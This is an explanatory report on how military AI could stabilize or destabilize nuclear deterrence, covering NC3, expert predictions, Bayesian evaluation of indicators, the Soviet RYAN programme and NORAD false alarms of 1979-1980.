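# Observable Indicators of Whether AI Is Stabilizing or Destabilizing Nuclear Deterrence

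## How nuclear deterrence works and where AI enters it

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by making the threat of nuclear retaliation credible. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. All nine are modernizing their arsenals while investing in military artificial intelligence (AI), according to *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Specialists disagree about AI's net sign, meaning whether AI, on balance, raises or lowers the chance of nuclear war compared with the same world without it. Some expect AI to make nuclear war less likely, some expect it to make war more likely, and many think the effect depends on who adopts the technology and how.

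### Retaliation and the temptation to strike first

A government that could destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike would have little to fear from starting a war. Each nuclear state therefore tries to keep a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) explains that accurate missiles long ago made fixed silos vulnerable, so the major powers also put weapons on submarines and mobile launchers. Submarines survive by staying hidden, and truck-mounted missiles survive by moving.

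Crisis stability exists when neither side in a crisis would gain by striking first and neither fears that the other would. Fear alone can lead to war, even if neither government wants one. Suppose one state has no intention of attacking, but its rival believes that it could find and destroy the rival's missiles. The rival then has a reason to fire before losing them. The first state can foresee this, which gives it a reason to strike even earlier.

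Geist and Lohn point out that the threat of overwhelming, automatic retaliation is the best guard against a surprise attack in peacetime. They call the same threat "a recipe for disaster" in a crisis, when leaders move nuclear forces to signal resolve and the other side may misread the movement. An AI system could plausibly reduce the risk of a surprise attack while making a crisis more dangerous, or the reverse.

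### From launch to decision

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and communication links that a state uses to warn of attack and to direct its nuclear weapons or hold them back. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites estimates that American NC3 includes about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Congressional Budget Office projects that sustaining and modernizing them will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

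The chain starts with the early-warning system, the satellites, radars and command posts that detect and assess missile launches. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust. Ground radars detect the missile later, once it has climbed above their horizon. The United States relies on two sources that work on different physical principles, typically infrared and radar, so that a fault in one kind of sensor does not produce a false warning from both. Officers assess the combined data, confer, and pass their judgment to the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces that "sole authority" to a 1948 policy paper. Hardened satellites and relay aircraft carry any order to bombers, submarines and missile crews.

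All of this has to happen during the attacking missile's flight if the president wants to respond before it lands. A long-range missile from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) on command and control. Analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information and decide. Governments do not publish how the remaining time is divided, so the times below are rough, except for the president's.

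| Step | Time, on a 30-minute flight | AI in use or planned, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | First few minutes | Rule-based software in use; machine learning to discard false tracks in development |
| Radars confirm it | Around the middle of the flight | As above |
| Officers assess the warning and confer | A few minutes, overlapping with the steps above | Software that merges sensor data in use; faster AI tools sought |
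| The president decides | Less than 10 minutes | No announced use; outside experts propose AI advice on escalation |
| The order travels and crews launch | A few minutes | AI for the cybersecurity of NC3 networks |
| Intelligence, war planning and maintenance, before any launch | Days to years | AI in use for conventional operations; sought for missile maintenance |

If the president takes ten minutes of a 30-minute missile flight to decide, about twenty remain for everything else. A submarine-launched missile that arrives in fifteen minutes doesn't leave enough time for the same procedure, so either every step goes faster, with less checking, or the president decides after the first warheads have landed. Flight times between neighbours such as India and Pakistan are even shorter.

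Launch on warning is a posture that allows retaliation after sensors detect an attack but before the warheads land. The Congressional Research Service links it to Cold War doctrine, which required the United States to be able to retaliate even against a massive attack with little warning. A president does not have to use the option. Defenders of the posture point this out and add that the country has other forces that would survive, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* But as long as the option exists, a false alarm could reach a leader who has minutes to act on it, and much of the hope and fear about AI concerns those minutes.

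### How much AI the chain contains

Where AI enters nuclear deterrence depends partly on what counts as AI. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, include automation used in nuclear operations for decades, such as the rule-based programs that identify a launch and calculate its trajectory. They also describe Pathfinder, a tool at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. Pathfinder merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that operators previously had to view in separate systems. By contrast, Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, found "no evidence" that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications systems or its formal decision procedures.

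Definitions can explain some of this gap, because a rule-based program gives the same output for the same input and a modern machine-learning model may not. But US plans for AI have also changed. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, said in 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and mentioned opportunities to bring machine learning into the nuclear systems architecture. By June 2026, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) had named AI in NC3 cybersecurity as an area of progress. Shanahan's statement now looks too strong for the supporting parts of NC3, but it still seems right about the decision to use nuclear weapons, which several nuclear states have pledged to leave to humans.

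Far more AI is used in systems around NC3 than in NC3 itself. Scharre and Depp judge that nuclear applications are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and they note that American forces used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, reported on one such tool, built from AI programs that carry out tasks with some independence. These are conventional systems, but their output still reaches the people who would brief a president, and Shanahan worries that those people may not know that AI shaped what they are reading.

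Nuclear and conventional forces also share some hardware. The United States uses the same early-warning satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and some of its bombers can carry either kind of weapon, an overlap that Chernavskikh and Palayer call entanglement. AI could enter nuclear warning through these shared systems, as a project from September 2026 illustrates. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for a *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The software is meant to combine satellite imagery, radar feeds and classified reports into a picture of missile threats within five seconds of the data's arrival, and ideally within two. It is also meant to attach confidence scores, show its reasoning and feed "automated workflows" directly, machine to machine. The solicitation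 describes only what the Pentagon wants, and outsiders cannot yet tell what it will field or whether nuclear warning officers will see the software's output.

Maintenance is probably a safer use of AI. The US Air Force wants a single AI interface for its Minuteman III missile records, which are now spread across some 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* (2026).

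The public record on Russia consists largely of two systems whose details are disputed. Perimeter, which dates from the end of the Cold War, would pass launch authority to field commanders if an attack had cut off the political leadership. Geist and Lohn cite Russian media accounts that it still exists and uses some kind of AI, while Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes disagreement over how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Poseidon is a nuclear-armed underwater drone meant to steer itself past American defences, and Horowitz reports controversy about how close it is to deployment. Outsiders know even less about China. When asked how far America's nuclear-armed adversaries had got with AI in their nuclear systems, Scharre and Depp began with China's public agreement with the United States in November 2024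 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. The agreement is evidence about policy, but observers can learn almost nothing from it about the software used in Chinese warning centres.

AI exposure is the extent to which the system under observation actually uses AI. It is fairly high in American conventional intelligence and planning, and apparently low in American nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3). Almost nothing is known about AI exposure in Russia and China.

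### What the experts predict

The positions in today's debate had already appeared by 2017, when the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held three workshops for nuclear and AI specialists. Geist and Lohn grouped the opinions they heard into three camps. "Complacents" thought the tasks that could upset the nuclear balance, such as telling real missile launchers from decoys, were too hard for any AI likely to exist by 2040. "Alarmists" thought an AI might manage such tasks and wanted it kept out of nuclear war altogether. "Subversionists" expected adversaries to trick or corrupt whatever AI a state deployed, which could either strengthen or weaken stability. Participants broadly agreed that advanced AI could severely damage stability, but disagreed about how.

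The complacent case has held up worst, at least where it relied on the limits of software, because Mishra and Reiner already describe AI systems that plan and carry out complex workflows on their own. Its other argument, that sensors will never collect enough data to find a hidden submarine, does not depend on progress in AI in the same way and remains unsettled.

The optimistic case for AI begins with more reliable warning of attack. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that would compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, discard tracks whose speed, shape or altitude do not fit, and spot faulty sensors before their readings cause alarm. This addresses a real problem, since technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, also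 wants AI to help planners foresee escalation. Peters imagines a model estimating how China would respond if American conventional weapons destroyed a naval base on Hainan: a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, 20% of no response, 10% of a nuclear strike on Guam and 2% of one on Hawaii. Humans would treat the forecast as one input and make the decision themselves.

Those numbers are invented for illustration, and the lack of real ones is a problem for the proposal. Peters argues that refusing to use AI would be irresponsible if it predicts an adversary's behaviour better than humans can, but the record of nuclear crises is too short to test whether it does. Horowitz raises a related problem for warning software, which would have to learn about attacks from simulations because no large set of real attacks exists. Warning is still a better candidate for AI than predicting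 behaviour, because missile tests and space launches provide many real launches to learn from, though not real attacks.

Sethi (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, gives the fullest recent statement of the opposite view. Shanahan similarly concludes that the risks of much faster nuclear decisions, or of less human involvement in them, probably outweigh the benefits. Their concerns begin with speed. Sethi grants that quick analysis could give leaders more time to think, but expects both sides to use it to act faster instead. Sethi notes that President Kennedy chose a naval blockade in the Cuban Missile Crisis partly because it was slow. Which of these happens is central to the disagreement, and the same software could produce either. Military organizations under pressure from rivals will choose whether to use the minutes saved in processing to deliberate or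 to act before the enemy does.

Opacity worsens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, because an officer who cannot see why a system rates a threat as credible has little to check the rating against. Shanahan expects the bias to be worst when time is short and the situation is ambiguous. Adversaries could make the problem worse with faked recordings of leaders or corrupted data.

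The threat to hidden forces is different because it can destabilize deterrence even if the technology does not work. If AI could combine enough sensor data to follow mobile launchers or submarines, second-strike forces would lose their protection. Geist and Lohn argued in 2018 that a rival's belief in such a capability is enough to be destabilizing, and that a capability that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. Sethi's partial reply is that no attacker can be certain of destroying everything, so the possibility of retaliation still deters. This is persuasive about a deliberate attack but less reassuring about the defender, who is also uncertain and may put missiles on higher alert as a precaution.

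A third group gives no single answer for all cases. Despite the benefits listed above, Agahi concludes that the outcome will depend on reliability and safeguards. Scharre and Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. Herbert Lin likewise sets out to weigh benefits against drawbacks in a 2025 article on AI and nuclear weapons, which Horowitz cites. In the most structured of these accounts, Horowitz argues that new technologies often go through an early period in which users trust them too much, and sometimes a later one in which users trust them too little. The danger from automation bias should peak in the first period. He adds that states confident in their second-strike forces have less reason to take risks with AI. He also doubts that militaries will rush into the worst uses, since they test their systems strictly and leaders dislike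 giving up control over escalation.

### What an observer should see

Horowitz also says that the evidence for an empirical assessment does not yet exist because AI's use in the nuclear domain is too new. But the predictions are specific enough to identify what evidence should appear as that use grows.

If the hopeful view is right, fewer false alarms should reach senior commanders, and operators should dismiss the remaining ones sooner. Intelligence staffs with AI tools should make fewer serious errors. Governments that trust their warning systems should have less reason to keep weapons ready for immediate launch, and officials in exercises should use the time they gain to ask questions or call the other side.

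If Sethi and Shanahan are right, we would expect errors to spread further before anyone catches them, and investigators to find that people accepted wrong outputs because a machine produced them. We would also expect states that fear their launchers could be found to disperse them, raise alert levels or move towards launch on warning. Players in wargames would be expected to escalate earlier and use crisis channels less. Some of this could happen even where AI performs well, because fear of a rival's AI is enough to make a state change its nuclear posture.

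If Horowitz is right, there should be no common trend. Errors should cluster in the first years after a system arrives and then decline, and states unsure of their ability to retaliate should adopt riskier uses than other states. An average across countries and years could hide both effects. The Complacents of 2017 would have expected the readings to stay flat. For now, everyone else should also expect flat readings in any part of the nuclear chain that still contains little AI.

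## What makes an observation evidence about AI's effect

Suppose a military installs AI software in its missile-warning centres and false alarms increase the following year. The software may have contributed little to the increase, since more missile tests, a new satellite or a war nearby could also cause false alarms. There might have been even more without the software. An observation is evidence about whether AI stabilizes or destabilizes deterrence overall only if it is more probable under one of those hypotheses than the other, and for most indicators the difference in probability is smaller than it appears.

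### The comparison with a world without AI

The net sign of AI's effect depends on a comparison with a world without AI, which nobody can observe. Comparing this year with last year can give the opposite answer. In an invented example, warning centres that adopted AI had 10 false alarms the year before and 12 the year after, while similar centres without AI went from 10 to 14 because rivals were testing more missiles. False alarms rose at the centres with AI, but those centres probably had two fewer than they would have had without the software.

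The overall risk of nuclear war can also move in the opposite direction from AI's effect on it. For example, the risk can rise every year while AI is lowering it, if other causes push it up faster.

### How far an observation should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that an observation justifies. In its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds, before the observation, that AI destabilizes deterrence rather than stabilizes it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if AI destabilizes deterrence, divided by its probability if AI stabilizes it. A ratio above 1 favours the destabilizing view, a ratio below 1 favours the stabilizing view, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

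An example with invented numbers shows how slowly observations can shift an estimate. An analyst starts at even odds and sees an event that had a probability of 0.7 if AI destabilizes deterrence and 0.5 if AI stabilizes it. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4, so the odds of destabilization become 1.4 to 1, a probability of 1.4 / 2.4, or 58%. The analyst would need seven independent observations of this strength, all pointing the same way, to get above 90%. It is easy to overreact to such an event because pessimists predicted it, even though it also had a 50% chance of happening if the optimists were right.

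If the event does not occur, that is also evidence. The ratio is then 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, and the estimate falls to 38%. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) apply this reasoning to the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor, using a Bayesian model they built to help an intelligence analyst decide when to issue a warning. They conclude that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which the Americans misinterpreted. A fleet approaching in secret is more likely to go silent than one on routine duty.

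AI exposure limits how large the ratio can be. Suppose AI handles only a tenth of the work in the example above, and the event has a probability of 0.5 in the other nine tenths regardless of AI's effect. The event's overall probability is then 0.52 if AI destabilizes and 0.50 if it stabilizes, so the same observation raises the estimated probability that AI is destabilizing from 50% to only 51%. Readings from parts of the nuclear chain that contain little AI therefore provide almost no evidence about AI's effect, however alarming or reassuring they are.

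### How indicators mislead

Rival causes are the most common problem at present. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Wars in Ukraine and Iran have involved nuclear-armed states, and China is expanding its arsenal. Any of these could lead a government to raise its alert level. If AI alone would lead a state to do so with probability 0.4 if it destabilizes deterrence and 0.2 if it stabilizes it, the likelihood ratio is 2. If other pressures would independently cause the same step with probability 0.75, the totals become 0.85 and 0.80, and the ratio drops to about 1.06. A higher alert level is then almost no evidence about AI's effect, while an unchanged one is somewhat better evidence that AI is stabilizing, with a ratio of 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75.

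Analysts can also count the same evidence twice. Two independent observations with likelihood ratios of 1.4 multiply to 1.96, which takes even odds to 66%. If both come from one leaked document, the second adds nothing, and the estimate should stay at the 58% given by the first alone. Blum and Paté-Cornell handle this by making each signal in their model depend on the reliability of its source as well as on what the enemy is doing, so doubt about a source applies to every signal from it. Nuclear indicators also often share a cause. A single crisis can raise alert levels, increase hotline traffic and leave tired officers monitoring screens in the same week.

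For some indicators, it is unclear whether an increase is good or bad. More calls on a crisis hotline could mean more crises or better handling of them. More recorded false alarms could mean worse software or staff becoming more willing to report mistakes. Even a technical improvement can be ambiguous. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* notes that AI could give leaders more warning time, but could also set off an arms race if it were used to track other countries' nuclear forces. More specific observations are easier to interpret. "The two governments talked more" has a likelihood ratio near 1, but "they talked before either moved its forces" points more clearly towards stability.

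An error that AI causes may reach the press, but an error it prevents usually leaves no trace. Suppose a tool prevents ten errors a year and causes two, and half of the errors it causes leak. The public learns of one failure a year and no successes, although the tool prevents far more errors than it causes. To correct for this, analysts can compare how likely a leak would be if the tool were harmful and if it were helpful. If the probability of at least one leaked AI error over five years is 0.95 for a harmful tool and 0.8 for a helpful one, the ratio is about 1.2, and a leak should raise the probability that the tool is harmful from 50% to only about 54%. Militaries can also create the opposite bias by classifying serious failures and publicizing successes, and outsiders rarely know which bias is larger.

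### The Soviet search for signs of attack

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union ran a large programme to collect indicators of a coming nuclear attack, and it had most of these faults. The fullest account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), for which the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews (published by the National Security Archive, 2015). Historians and officials still disagree about how frightened the Soviet leadership was. The board concluded that key leaders genuinely feared an American first strike.

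The programme was called RYAN, or VRYAN in the board's spelling, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". It included a computer model that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had developed in the 1970s. The model contained about 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. It fixed American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it. KGB experts considered a score of 60 safe, 70 comfortable and anything below 40 dangerously inferior. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

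KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively stronger, so they treated a low score as a warning. But a stagnating Soviet economy would have lowered the score whether or not Washington was planning a war, so the score had a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of American intentions. The board suspected that the model was still influential because almost all the top Soviet leaders had trained as engineers and it offered a way to quantify a confusing situation. It is unclear how much the model affected their thinking, and the board found no evidence that the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership body, ever based contingency plans on it.

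The other part of RYAN relied on people. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a major conference of its officers that the new American administration was preparing for war, and he made warning of an attack their top collection priority. KGB stations abroad had to watch the American president's airborne command post, the flow of gold and money on Wall Street, and the movement of fine jewellery and rare paintings. London had to monitor banks, post offices and slaughterhouses. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study, adds that memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 influenced the programme, and that the KGB abandoned its usual caution in collecting the information.

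None of the London officers who worked on RYAN's political reporting believed an attack was imminent, according to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. They sent alarming reports anyway because Moscow kept asking for them. In March 1984 the station cabled Moscow a British newspaper's story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority message "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message that month after listening to the BBC. When the station reported a local blood donor campaign, which matched an item on RYAN's list of indicators, headquarters singled out the report for praise. Reports usually arrived without context or specific sources, so Moscow could not easily tell that some came from the news. The board describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which the leaders' fear led to more reports, which increased that fear.

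Hospitals also need blood in peacetime, so a donor campaign was about equally likely whether or not an attack was planned. The officers' incentives further weakened the evidence. If an officer sends alarming reports whatever happens, those reports have a likelihood ratio of 1, and even a hundred of them provide no evidence of an attack. Moscow introduced a sensible correction in February 1983, requiring stations to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing. In principle, this would have recorded the absence of warning signs, but the London station often missed the deadline, and the praise went to officers who found something.

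American analysts faced the opposite problem and also handled it badly. They could see Soviet submarines shortening their launch times and aircraft in Eastern Europe going on alert during a NATO exercise in November 1983. These actions could have been part of a propaganda campaign, a result of Kremlin infighting, or preparations by leaders who expected an attack. In two 1984 estimates, the intelligence agencies firmly rejected the idea that Soviet leaders saw a real danger of war. The board criticized them for explaining away facts that did not fit. It wanted analysts to give each explanation a rough probability and separately estimate the harm that could result from wrongly rejecting it.

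If ignoring a real danger from AI would do nine times as much harm as guarding against an imaginary one, precautions make sense once the probability of danger passes 10%. A government can therefore have good reason to restrict AI in nuclear systems even if it thinks AI is probably stabilizing. Its decision to do so is not itself evidence that AI is destabilizing, because the harm a mistake would do does not make the danger more probable.

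### Separating AI's effect from everything else

Reviewing incidents one at a time is probably the most direct way to find out what AI contributed. For each error, investigators would reconstruct how it began, who or what passed it on and what stopped it, and then ask whether the same thing would have happened without the AI. They might find that the software created the error, repeated someone else's, caught it or played no part. This only works if operators also log the errors that AI catches, which partly corrects the unequal visibility. Investigators also need to know what their own side was doing. The board found that many American officials had been unable to match secret US military activity with the Soviet moves that may have been responses to it. Without that match, they could easily mistake a reaction for an unprompted move.

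Comparing systems with high and low AI exposure accounts better for rival causes, since a war or an expired treaty should affect both groups. American nuclear command has many separate systems that could be compared. The Federation of American Scientists stresses that AI uses across the nuclear enterprise carry very different risks, with modelling ageing warheads much less dangerous than early warning. Because of these differences, if the military gives AI the easiest tasks first, the systems with AI will look safer for reasons unrelated to AI. If, as Horowitz argues, states unsure of their second-strike forces will take more risks with AI, comparisons between countries would have the opposite bias.

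Comparisons like these can measure errors but not a rival's fear. If one country's AI frightens its rival into dispersing missiles, the effect appears in the rival's behaviour, and the rival may use no AI. An analyst who treated the rival as the low-exposure group would conclude that AI had no effect, or even a calming one.

Writing predictions down beforehand guards against a different failing, deciding after an event that it supports what one already believed. The board endorsed an earlier CIA review panel's advice that every intelligence estimate list the future developments that would change its conclusions. The 1984 estimates contained no such list. Specialists on AI and nuclear weapons could publish likelihood ratios, stating how probable they think a given event is under each view, before anyone knows whether it will happen.

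### Asking forecasters how far they would move

Researchers have tried something close to this for AI risk in general. In *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute project, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for near-term events that would change estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events in many fields. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, named events that would shift it substantially and estimated the new probability if they occurred. The team turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical about extinction from AI, then judged all 75 quickly and spent about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list.

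The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their forecast. A question scores low if it asks about a dramatic but very unlikely event, or about a likely event that would change nobody's mind. They express each score as a percentage of the maximum, which is the score of a question whose answer would settle the matter completely. The table shows some of the superforecasters' average scores.

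| Event | Chance of happening | Change in extinction estimate if it happens | Share of maximum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world responds ineffectively, by 2050 | 6% | × 23 | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut many people out of banking, voting, travel or similar, by 2030 | 16% | × 13 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years to 2030 | 33% | × 2.5 | 1.68% |
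| AI involvement in nuclear arms, by 2030 | 18% | × 1.5 | 0.68% |
| AI passes a well-known Turing test bet, by 2030 | 43% | × 1.1 | 0.27% |

Seven superforecasters answered the nuclear question, which came from an expert who would worry if countries brought AI decision-making into their nuclear launch process. Multiplying the group's average starting estimate of roughly 0.25% by 1.5 gives about 0.38%. When an outcome is this unlikely, the multiplier is almost the same as the likelihood ratio, so these forecasters treated AI in the launch process as evidence about as strong as the invented observation above, which had a ratio of 1.4. If countries do not bring AI into the launch process by 2030, the same averages imply that the estimate should fall by about a tenth.

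The question's wording makes that number hard to interpret. The answer counts as "yes" if an official of a nuclear power says that the country has put AI into its nuclear control system or launch protocol, or plans to. It also counts as "yes" if an official blames AI for a nuclear incident, or if AI becomes a main worry of nuclear experts while US government spending on AI reaches 0.1% of GDP. An announcement, an accident and a change in expert opinion should each affect an observer's view differently. US Strategic Command's 2025 statement about bringing machine learning into the nuclear systems architecture might already meet the first condition, but it is much weaker evidence than an accident would be.

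The results suggest that careful interviews produce better indicators than choosing popular questions does. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The rankings of individual questions are much weaker evidence, because none of the differences between single questions was statistically significant. One forecaster also largely accounted for the high score of the question about people shut out of banking and voting. That person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. McCaslin and colleagues also report that participants often struggled at first to give logically consistent answers, and that there is little evidence on whether people make such conditional forecasts accurately.

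The starting estimates also changed between the main survey in July 2023 and a follow-up in early 2024. Two of seven superforecasters raised their probability of extinction about fourfold, which increased the group's average from 0.25% to 0.94%. News or more time spent thinking about the scenarios may have caused this. The shift was larger than the one these forecasters expected from learning that AI had been introduced into nuclear arms.

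People who disagree may also need different indicators. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a related project by the same institute, sceptics tended to say that demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would shift their views, while the most informative questions for the worried group tended to concern AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Optimists and pessimists about AI's effect on nuclear deterrence may differ as much about what would change their minds, and it would be useful to find out before the next incident.

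McCaslin and colleagues suggest trying their method on nuclear policy. AI's net effect on deterrence would be harder to study than extinction, which either happens or does not, because measuring that effect requires a comparison with a world without AI, which nobody will ever observe. Forecasters would need a substitute outcome, such as the use of a nuclear weapon in war by 2040. They could estimate its probability twice, once assuming that military AI spreads as they expect and once assuming that its use stays at today's level, and then say how each indicator would change the gap between the two estimates.

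## False alarms in missile warning systems

From 1977 to 1983, officers in American command posts held about a thousand conference calls to decide whether something on their screens could be a missile threat to North America. They escalated to a more senior conference six times, and never to the level that includes the president. These counts are probably the best public baseline for judging how AI affects missile warning, although they take some work to interpret.

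### The conference system

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated a run of false alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater 1980) describes the four command posts that shared the work of missile warning: NORAD in Colorado, Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its backup in Maryland. NORAD received data from every sensor and sent its analysis to the other three. Those three also received data directly from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, so they could check part of NORAD's analysis.

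The lowest level was the missile display conference, a call among the duty officers. It usually began when a satellite detected heat resembling the exhaust of a Soviet missile. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground look similar in infrared, so a system sensitive enough to catch every launch also detects many of them. Officers held routine display conferences about harmless events and sensor changes, and others about possible threats. NORAD's commander ended the call by judging whether a threat existed.

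If a threat seemed possible, officers convened a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and took the first steps to protect American forces. The top level was the missile attack conference, which would include the president. A White House chart published by the National Security Archive shows that a threat assessment conference became a missile attack conference immediately if NORAD had medium or high confidence in the threat.

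Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine display conferences and 78 display conferences about possible threats in 1979. For the first half of 1980, they counted 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. Over those 18 months, officers convened four threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conference.

The four false alarms had little in common. On October 3, 1979, a radar in Oregon reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile. William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the rules required the Pentagon's duty officer to bring in Brzezinski and the defense secretary. The officer held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. Two days later, Odom reported in *Causes of False Warning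 of SLBM Launch* (1979) that investigators had found no malfunction and that a falling Soviet space object now looked less likely as the cause. Hart and Goldwater nevertheless listed the cause as a rocket body falling out of orbit.

Computers caused two of the three threat assessment conferences, but the one on March 15, 1980, followed a real missile launch. Soviet forces fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the projected path of one covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980).

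### The computer errors of 1979 and 1980

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's live warning display showed a simulated Soviet attack generated by test software. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president on board. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests, but its request failed for lack of funds. Officers doubted the display because the satellites and radars were working and detected no attack.

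Records conflict on how quickly NORAD officers doubted the warning. The officers told Hart afterward that they had seen a very high probability of error almost from the start. But a later National Security Archive publication reports that eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an "Attack Was Underway".

A failed 46-cent chip caused the false alarm of June 3, 1980. NORAD's computers constantly sent the other command posts a message to show that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip, which was in a device that prepared these messages, began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

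At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Staff there called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller still ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, so they could escape if the attack was real. The display cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Then the display showed land-based missiles heading for the United States, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched ones.

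The Pentagon's duty officer convened a display conference and then a threat assessment conference. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off, which was standard procedure for a threat assessment conference. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognized the data as false within minutes. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not fit the pattern of an attack, and different posts saw different numbers. They report that the duty officer convened the senior conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no danger. One of the four threat assessment conferences in the count therefore took place after the command posts knew the warning was false.

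The same chip caused two other false alarms, making three in ten days, and the response stopped at a different stage each time. On May 28 the Strategic Air Command display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, according to a memo to President Carter in the National Security Archive, and officers took no alert action because it was so brief. On June 6 NORAD ran its computers in the June 3 configuration to find the fault, and the false missiles reappeared. Bomber crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) describes the data as almost identical to those of June 3. This time, though, nobody convened a threat assessment conference.

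None of the routine conferences in Hart and Goldwater's count came from equipment errors. NORAD's spokesmen thought that computers or communications equipment transmitted false information two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of these errors before June 1980. A false alarm created by AI software would probably count as an equipment error, so the baseline is weakest for the type of error most relevant to this report.

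Accounts differ on whether the alarms were dangerous. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had in no way been close to nuclear war, because people had correctly recognized the machines' errors. They also defended the order to start the bombers' engines, since bombers have only minutes to escape an attack. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarizes, argues that officers might have launched the bombers or done worse if a Soviet missile test had coincided with one of the alarms, or if relations had been in crisis. His argument is about how much depended on the timing, so it can be right even if Hart and Goldwater were right about what happened in 1980.

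### What the yearly counts measure

Barbara Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, obtained a longer series from NORAD.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
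| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

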